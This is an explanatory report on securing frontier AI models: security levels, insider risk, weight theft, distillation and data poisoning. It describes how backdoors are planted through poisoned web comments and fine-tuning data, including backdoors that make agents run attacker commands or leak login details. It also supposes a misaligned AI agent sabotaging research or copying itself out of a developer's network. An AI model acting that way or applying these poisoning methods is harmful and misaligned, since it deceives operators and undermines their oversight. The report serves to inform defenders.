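Researchers, and AI models that carry out research, work mostly in the wider network, where they can run unreviewed experiments in confined machines. Data from outside is held in a separate staging area for screening, because a training file or prompt may contain material that manipulates a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that solving this will require research breakthroughs.

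This standard has a broader goal than RAND's original scale. It covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, and it protects research code, inputs and outputs as well as weights. Meeting it would therefore give customers better evidence that the model they use is the intended one, though the gap in screening means attackers could still compromise the model with poisoned data.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

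A site that only runs finished models can be simpler than one where researchers change models every day. RAND takes advantage of this in its August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre, a purpose-built SL5 site. The design combines three established engineering methods.

Partitioning divides the system into compartments, each with a narrow task and only the access it needs. For example, the compartment that receives customers' requests does not need access to the model's weights. An attacker who breaks into it still has to get into another compartment to reach the weights, and engineers can concentrate their checks on the few places where compartments exchange data.

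A data diode is a hardware device that lets information travel in only one direction. A typical optical diode has only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no software change can create a return path. An inference service, however, has to receive requests and return answers. It can use one diode for each direction, but an attacker could still send stolen data out through the outgoing path, so the operator has to control what passes through it.

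Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets a written specification. Unlike testing, which tries a sample of cases, a proof covers every case the specification describes. RAND applies formal methods to high-assurance components and to the protocols by which compartments communicate. It keeps those components minimal because proofs become much harder as systems grow. A design can be proven to meet its specification and still be insecure if the specification contains a mistake or leaves out a route of attack, such as a chip's electrical emissions.

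The site operates under severe restrictions, with limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed in. A company that updates its chatbot every week or lets customers attach their own tools would find it hard to use. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and argues that builders could start with proven technology.

### People inside and AI agents inside

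Insider risk was one of the few subjects on which RAND's experts broadly agreed. They considered people with legitimate access a major risk across many of the nine categories, since an insider can also help with a physical intrusion or a technical attack. Much of the danger comes from employees' honest mistakes.

Formal screening does not guarantee that an organisation will keep spies out, as cases from US agencies show. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, and RAND attributes her recruitment to her political views. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said he did it for money. Both worked for organisations with stronger powers to investigate their staff than any AI company has. These examples include only spies who were eventually caught, so they cannot show how often screening works.

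The SL5 standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to what they can access. Checks range from basic ones at the lowest level to interviews with the employee and their references at the highest, and monitoring becomes more intensive as the level rises. Only staff at the highest level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they must always do so in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this system the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough or whether companies will need help from the state. According to NIST's catalogue, using personnel records to monitor staff may reveal warning signs such as lasting conflicts with colleagues, but could also raise significant privacy concerns.

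An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments inside a developer's network has valid credentials and a legitimate reason to be there, much like an employee. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model, which might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network, as a distinct form of insider threat. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Many defences against spies, such as isolation and narrow permissions, also restrict an agent, but the first version of the standard contains no measures specific to misaligned AI.

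Some defences against human insiders do not carry over to AI agents. A company cannot interview an agent's former employers. The two-person rule is also weaker when a company runs thousands of copies of the same model. The rule relies on employees having different histories and loyalties, so that a spy who recruits one has not recruited the other. Copies of one model may share a hidden fault or respond to the same malicious instruction, so if one copy requests an export of weights and another approves it, the second approval adds little protection. Requiring a person to approve the export avoids this problem, provided that the person has time to examine the request.

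### What AI changes for attackers

RAND's attacker classes describe human effort, and AI can replace some of it. An attacker with a capable model might attempt more break-ins, succeed more often, or take on targets previously beyond their skill. RAND warned in 2024 that its scores reflected feasibility at the time and might change substantially.

The scale still works after this change, because RAND defines a class by what an operation can do and uses labels such as "amateur" only as illustrations. If a lone hacker with AI agents can match ten professionals working for several months, his operation belongs in OC3. But the number of people who can reach each class changes, and a company that chose SL2 because no crime syndicate was interested in it would then have to reconsider. AI helps less with other parts of the definition, such as running a network of human agents or tapping a cable,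 so it does not give every skilled criminal the capabilities of a state.

The speed of attackers is another concern, especially when they exploit flaws for which a fix already exists. Older cases show that attackers could be slow and still succeed. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware earned a reported $5.9 million by 2018 using flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

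Suppose an operator installs fixes every 30 days, and each flaw becomes public, along with its fix, at a random point in that cycle. If attackers need 60 days to build a working attack, the operator always installs the fix first. If AI cuts that to five days, the operator is exposed for an average of 25² ÷ 60, or about 10 days, per flaw. Installing fixes every five days would remove the exposure again. RAND's levels call for "moderately frequent", "frequent" and "very frequent" updates at SL1, SL2 and SL3 respectively, but how often that should be depends on how fast attackers work.

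Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, expects attackers to benefit sooner because defenders have to evaluate a tool, get approval and coordinate its introduction across critical systems. Nevo also reports that the share of companies using AI-powered systems to manage cybersecurity rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. This rapid adoption is some evidence against Nevo's view, but buying such a system is quicker than repairing everything it finds. Thiergart and colleagues also expect attackers to exploit AI defences by writing code that deceives the models reviewing it.

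### Whether any site can resist a determined state

RAND's experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Past breaches give reason for pessimism. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered serious ones despite heavy spending on security. Isolating networks from the internet has not fully protected them either. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malicious software that attackers had used over 15 years to reach isolated networks through USB devices, and it suspected that states were involved in every case. One of RAND's experts said that tests on classified networks, which should have no contact with the internet, detected about 300 unintended communications a year.

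This evidence is biased towards successful attacks, because a state's failure to enter a site rarely makes the news. Secret successes bias it in the other direction, since most of the national security experts' examples never became public and advanced attackers usually remain undetected for years. The breached organisations also ran general-purpose networks with many users, which are much harder to defend than a small site with fixed software.

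RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", but in 2026 it wrote that builders could create an SL5 inference site with existing technology. These statements are easier to reconcile because the 2024 assessment covered training, research and public services, while the 2026 design covers only inference under tight restrictions. Nevo likewise argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes small inference sites as a first step and estimates that full-scale ones would cost tens of billions of dollars.

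Attacking a finished site tests whether its design works. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises in which US agencies would use unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception against important AI systems. A successful intrusion would prove that a site falls short of SL5, but a failed one would be weaker evidence that the site meets it, because an exercise lasting weeks cannot reproduce an operation lasting years.

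### What strict controls cost

The measures that experts expected to slow research or damage a company's culture were the most controversial. For example, some experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable.

A simple calculation helps explain the demand. Suppose that one employee in a thousand would accept a bribe, independently of the others. The probability that a group of *n* includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for a group of 1,000 and 3 percent for a group of 30. If a theft requires two such people, the probability that the group includes enough of them falls to about 26 percent and 0.04 percent. The independence assumption understates the risk, since a spy who has recruited one employee can ask her whom to approach next. Still, a two-person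 rule reduces the risk by a much larger proportion in a small group than in a large one.

A company can reduce the burden of security on research by letting many researchers use the weights through a restricted interface while very few can copy them. RAND's researchers think this helps significantly. It helps less with work that needs direct access, such as examining a model's internal calculations. Under the SL5 standard, a researcher must wait for new analysis code to be tested and signed before running it in an enclave, even if she has only corrected a typo.

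Training across several sites would be disrupted more, because transfers above an enclave's bandwidth limit have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative solution, in which sites exchange gradients once a day, compared with 8,640 times a day if a conventional run exchanged them every ten seconds. They acknowledge that this rule might make training across sites infeasible, and they ask for evidence that encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to relax it.

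Competition makes each of these burdens harder to accept. Nevo argues that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. He proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. This postpones the slowdown in research but not the expense, because somebody has to pay for the building and the special chips even if the company never activates SL5.

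### The levels that developers meet

No public register shows which security level each developer has reached, and RAND did not intend its 2024 benchmarks as a certification scheme. Many of its experts believed organisations had already adopted many of the lower-level measures. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most AI companies at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. This is an outsider's judgement and may be out of date.

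Companies' promises are a poor substitute for measuring their security, because a company may protect its models better or worse than it has promised. Nevo reviewed the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Google DeepMind planned to apply SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, although SL2 does not cover crime syndicates or insiders. Nevo found no commitment to specific security measures in OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

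Anthropic uses its own scale and has published a report on how it implements its "ASL-3 Security Standard". The report covers the attackers considered, access controls, monitoring and audits. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name, so a customer cannot assume that a developer claiming to meet one also claims to meet the other. To compare two developers, the customer would need to know which attackers each considers and whether an outsider has tested the controls.

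There is less doubt about SL5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, states that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach that level. The institute has an interest in the project, but Nevo and RAND's 2024 report reach the same conclusion, and SL5 will not be available before 2028 on the task force's own timetable.

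## Theft of model weights and copying through queries

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, such as filters that block some requests, logs of what customers ask, and staff who can close abusive accounts. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, or search it for weaknesses and then exploit them in the version the developer still serves. Safety tests run with the filters in place are therefore a poor guide to what the stolen copy will do.

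The thief also avoids the cost of training, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes as a growing incentive. The thief still has to pay for the hardware to run the model, and the copy becomes outdated as the developer releases better models.

### Routes out and the limits on them

Weights can leave a site over the network, with an employee who has legitimate access, or on a storage device that somebody carries out. They can also leak from copies elsewhere, such as backups or a partner's servers. An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a network in a given time, only addresses the network route. It works because weights are so large. For a model with one trillion weights at one byte each:

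Size: 1 trillion bytes = 1 terabyte (TB) = 8 trillion bits

Over a link of 10 gigabits per second: 8 trillion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

Under a cap of 50 gigabytes (GB) a day: 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 days

The longer the transfer takes, the more time defenders have to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability of detection per day. If it were 10 percent, a thief who needed 20 days would have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, chance of finishing unnoticed. The real chance is probably higher, because a method that escapes monitoring on the first day may well escape it on the other 19. Thieves can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues found, mainly in tests on small open models, that thieves can compress weights much further than operators normally do.

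The cap must still leave room for customers' answers. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages of 500 words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 30 kilobytes, so 50 GB a day would be enough for about 1.7 million users. If each user also received a one-megabyte image, daily traffic would exceed 1.7 TB. Under a cap that allowed this much traffic, an attacker could extract the whole model in about 14 hours unless the operator could detect data hidden in the answers. Egress limits therefore protect a text service much better than one that generates images or video.

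An intruder could also steal the weights faster by taking parts from several sites. If ten sites hold the same weights and each is allowed to send out 50 GB a day, an intruder with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in two days.

Developers have published little about their own limits. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on data leaving the systems where it keeps its weights, and that access to the weights required authorisation from two people. It gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for Claude. OpenAI stated in June 2024 that access to the storage for its research weights needed approval from several people, and that its research network could send data only to listed destinations. Such a list blocks transfers to unlisted servers, but it does not limit how much data an attacker can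 send to a listed server they have taken over. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and the controls may have changed since.

### Whether anyone has stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding now needs qualifying because of events at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses.

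Intruders broke into Fireworks' systems twice in October 2026. On 9 November the company confirmed that the intrusions had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incomplete models were unfinished weights belonging to a few customers, as 杨 reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026). In its first notice, a month earlier, Fireworks had reported no sign that model data were affected.

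The intruders may not have been seeking model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the group as financially motivated, and Fireworks linked the attack to a wave of crimes in which hackers hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. An intruder who gains access to a file also does not necessarily keep a usable copy. So far, no one has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's finished weights.

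Weights have also leaked from outside the developer's own premises, where its egress limit would have made no difference. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's older models.

There have also been near misses. Researchers from the security company Wiz broke into three hosting platforms, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, and gained access to other customers' private models, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). They reported the flaws, and the platforms fixed them. An employee of Elon Musk's company xAI published a key that gave access to at least 60 private models for about two months, according to KrebsOnSecurity's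 *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). A stranger could use the key to query those models but not to download their weights. In July 2026 an intruder reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and mentions no evidence of tampering with public models.

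The small number of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a careful thief leaves few traces and a company that finds some has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Forensic watermarks could help with the lack of traces. The developer hides a mark in the weights, which can later show where a suspicious model came from. Brown and colleagues found this cheap and reasonably robust, and preferred it to the other defences they tested. But a watermark cannot prevent theft, and it is of little use if the thief never lets anyone examine the copy.

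### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to the weights. In a method called distillation, it sends the model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This needs no break-in because the service sells the answers, although a company barred from the service may have to hide its identity.

Egress limits do not help against copying through queries. A competitor that collected 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would receive 64 GB of text, at about four bytes per token. That text would be spread over weeks or months and sent to accounts that appear to belong to ordinary customers.

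In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
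| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounts for less than 1 percent. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread their requests over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

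Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Outsiders cannot check that evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and uses the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory that accused the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also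 thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. The advisory makes Anthropic's account more credible, but it may rest partly on Anthropic's own data.

Anthropic's post includes no response from the companies it accuses. The trade site AI CERTs reports that the Chinese government called the American accusations "baseless", but this denial does not address the specific claims about accounts and metadata.

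### How much the copier gains

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic likewise claims that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Brown and colleagues, however, cite earlier research in which models distilled through queries typically performed significantly worse than the original.

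Both claims can be true, since a copy may be worse than the original and still much better than what its maker could have built alone. The amount of data does not show how much the copying helped. The 16 billion tokens in the example above are only about 0.2 percent of the 7 trillion on which Alibaba trained its Qwen2 model. However, developers use small sets of carefully chosen examples late in training to teach skills such as coding, and the campaigns sought this kind of material. A good test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers. Only the accused companies could do that with their own models, so outsiders can only infer the size of the benefit.

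Anthropic also concedes that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Distillation therefore saves a competitor some research and data collection, but the competitor still needs the computing power. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model at once, while a distiller has to train its own model to imitate the behaviour it asked about.

This difference is one reason to hesitate over the word "theft". The developer still has its weights, nobody has broken into its data centre, and somebody paid for the answers or at least obtained them through an account. The advisory recognises distillation as a legitimate and useful technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models. Critics can add that these developers trained on enormous amounts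 of other people's writing, often without asking.

The argument for calling this "theft" is that the distillers used fraudulent accounts to get something the owner had refused to sell them. "Unauthorised copying" covers this without implying that anyone took the weights. Distillation also raises a safety problem for the people who use the copy. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that collects only answers about coding will not collect many refusals. But a distiller can also add its own safeguards, and only testing the new model can show whether it did.

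### What countermeasures cost honest users

Limiting requests per account is the simplest defence, but a large network of accounts easily defeats it. If each of 24,000 accounts could send only 100 requests a day, together they could still send 16 million in less than a week. Yet a programmer whose coding agent makes thousands of requests a day would reach that limit within hours.

Checking who is behind an account addresses the problem more directly. Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these routes most. The extra paperwork falls on students, researchers and small companies, many of whom have little money for the alternatives. Anthropic also looks for coordinated accounts sending huge numbers of similar requests, and shares signs of such campaigns with other developers and cloud companies. Resellers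 mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so closing their accounts cuts off those customers too.

Some developers hide the model's reasoning, the text it generates while working towards an answer, and show users only a summary or the answer. This deprives a distiller of valuable training material, but it also makes it harder for honest users to see where an answer went wrong, which matters most to people who rely on the model for answers they cannot easily check. The protection is also incomplete. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers found a flaw at OpenAI that exposed hidden reasoning to reuse. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to thezvi in *AI #192*.

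Anthropic is also trying to develop safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. If such a safeguard changed the answers given to suspicious accounts, an honest customer flagged by mistake would be using something different from the model that the testers examined, and might never know.

Governments can add penalties, but these have to reach companies abroad. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan the US government announced that spring would frighten Chinese developers. The September advisory at least names the companies, which may make American firms more careful about doing business with them.

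### Why ideas are harder to guard than a file

A competitor who knows the method for training a model does not need its weights or its answers to queries. According to RAND's report on algorithmic insights, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal the method. Under the cap of 50 GB a day, a terabyte of weights takes 20 days to transfer, while a one-page description of about three kilobytes takes roughly five thousandths of a second.

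Employees also take insights with them when they change jobs. If a rival later uses the same technique, a forensic watermark cannot show whether the rival stole the idea, hired someone who knew it, or discovered it independently.

RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know all of any important insight. At the lowest two of RAND's five security levels, companies mostly extend ordinary security practice. The third level adds formal classification of secrets and separate network segments. Protection against highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel. RAND expects some of these measures to take years and perhaps require government help.

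OpenAI's experience suggests how far a company may be from this. Former employees and others cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* said that anyone there with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven, but limits on network traffic would not stop a recorder hidden in a meeting room. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

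Messaging systems are another weak point. According to thezvi, security testers got into Anthropic's staff chat service, Slack, through flaws in other companies' products. A research group's chat history may contain months of discussion about what worked and what failed.

Compartments also slow down the research they protect, because a scientist who cannot read about a colleague's failed experiment may repeat it. RAND leaves each organisation to decide which insights justify slower research. Organisations have to decide early, because they cannot restrict an idea to a small group after hundreds of employees have read it.

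## Poisoned data, altered models and compromised software

Theft leaves the developer's own model unchanged, but after tampering, customers can no longer be sure they are getting the model that testers examined. Tampering often doesn't require breaking into the data centre, because developers bring in text, pre-trained models and software from outside.

### Where tampering enters

| Stage | What an attacker might change | Access the attacker needs |
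|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Web pages, contributed examples | Often none |
| Choosing pre-trained components | A published model that the developer adapts | An account on a sharing platform |
| Installing libraries | Code that runs during training or inference | A library maintainer's credentials |
| Training | Data, settings or checkpoints | The developer's systems |
| Storing the model | The weights, or code stored with them | The storage or download site |
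| Deployment | The model version, the filters, or documents that the service retrieves | The operator's systems or the document collection |

Tampered hardware can also corrupt a model at several of these stages.

Data collection is the most exposed stage because anyone can publish a web page. Some image datasets contain only web addresses, so whoever acquires an address can change what later developers download from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, an attacker could use this method to poison 0.01 percent of the LAION-400M dataset, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images, for about $60.

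An attacker can also poison the documents that a service retrieves when it answers, without changing the model. The survey cites an experiment in which attacks using five malicious documents per target question succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. An operator who finds such documents can delete them, but a behaviour learned in training stays in the model's weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Malware scanners already look for malicious code. Altered weights are numbers that make the model behave differently under some condition, so they contain no malicious code for a scanner to find.

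### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

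The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (essentially weights) from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

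The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The team measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-parameter model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Under the old assumption, an attacker targeting the largest model would have needed 0.1 percent of its 260 billion tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

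Gibberish is a nuisance, and the model's owner would soon notice it if the trigger were common. The evidence for more harmful behaviour comes from a smaller experiment. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further on a smaller set of examples), to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, so the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But the attack required access to fine-tuning data, which developers usually control more closely than text from the web.

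Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. In another experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean data. They also left open whether complex behaviour requires more poisoned documents. Their largest model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it is an extrapolation to assume that the same constant number of poisoned documents would work on those.

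### Getting into the data and surviving later training

An attacker who posts poisoned text online cannot be sure that any developer will train on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They simulated the comments instead of posting them, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for public datasets:

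Page has comments × comment survives extraction × page survives filtering = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to plant 250 documents in the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools. The estimated rate is probably somewhat high, because it counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, and some sites require a login or have moderators. Poisoned advertisements failed completely because the crawler did not collect their text. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. This removed gibberish-type poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims the team had planted.

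In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined two issues that the 2025 study left open, later training and harmful behaviour. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer, using only clean data for all the later training. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

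| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request (%) | Trigger is a rare string placed by the attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Later training on clean data does not reliably remove a harmful backdoor. Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries makes it look more reliable than it is on any one try, since an agent with an 8 percent chance of producing the command each time would produce it at least once about 93 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

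This experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 in the earlier study. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, a figure from a single training run. A few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can make an agent run a harmful command after realistic later training.

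The findings on model size also conflict. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that later training left about 40 percent of the poison's effect in their smallest model and less than 15 percent in larger ones. The planted behaviours may explain the difference, since Hu's team planted a specific command and Graf's team planted a mild preference for one company over its competitor. Neither team trained a model with more than 4 billion parameters.

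In fine-tuning too, *SilentCall* (2026) found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned a backdoor. The backdoor made an agent send out login details while giving the user its usual reply. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent did this even without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

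Testers cannot try every possible trigger because there are too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about 32 years, and a trigger can be longer than three tokens.

General tests of quality do not reliably reveal poisoning either. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model. On one set of ordinary requests, the poisoned agents never produced the harmful command. These results would give a customer no reason to prefer the clean model.

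Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove one. More specialised training has had better results in some test models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

### Detectors and their error rates

Models tend to memorise their training data, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to find backdoors. It prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which can cause a backdoored model to reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests phrases from this output. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to recover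 the exact phrase.

The scanner needs the weights, so a customer of a closed service cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had fixed-response backdoors (88 percent) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

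Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 percent of the time. Even a much lower rate matters when backdoors are rare. If a platform held 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, a scanner that found 88 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the clean ones would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones. More than nine in ten alarms would be false.

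An early test of another scanner shows that its error rate depends on which labels count as an alarm. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a trial on eight models, in which the scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". Rejecting only the "backdoored" models would have produced no errors, but rejecting the "suspicious" ones too would have ruled out every clean model. The developers used this trial to improve the scanner, so it is not an independent test.

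Some detectors examine a model while it runs. The one in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) checks whether the meaning of the model's answers has drifted from a baseline. It was right 92.5 percent of the time with no false positives, so all its errors were missed backdoor responses. But it was tested on only one backdoored model, and the researchers call for trials on more models and other types of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites simple classifiers that use a model's internal calculations to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they scored a harmful case higher than a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time.

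A detector may also provide useful clues without finding the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for prompts related to whatever a suspect model has secretly learned. For one model whose trigger was a word about deployment, the method returned other phrases about deployment as its top results. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search.

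It is unclear how far detection can improve. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compared how many examples an attacker needs to plant a trigger with how many a defender needs to learn to recognise it. For triggers made of up to ten strings that must all appear together, the two numbers were about the same. This suggests that such backdoors are not hidden in the way a good cipher hides a message. However, the defender in this experiment had examples correctly labelled to show which inputs were triggers, and a real defender usually has none.

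Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does as well as what it has learned, because the agent still has to run the harmful command, whatever the trigger is. An operator can confine the agent to an isolated environment, permit only listed actions, or require a person to confirm risky ones. These measures do not protect against a chatbot that gives a patient false medical advice, because the harm is in the text itself.

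### Malicious files and compromised packages

Microsoft explains that an attacker can put malware in a model file or its accompanying data so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. The model may still answer every question correctly while the code copies other files on the server. Malware scanners catch some of these files, and formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, keep code out of the model file itself.

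Software libraries carry the same risk to more machines, because developers install them automatically and one library often installs others. Guo and Tomlinson mention a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, through a malicious dependency called torchtriton.

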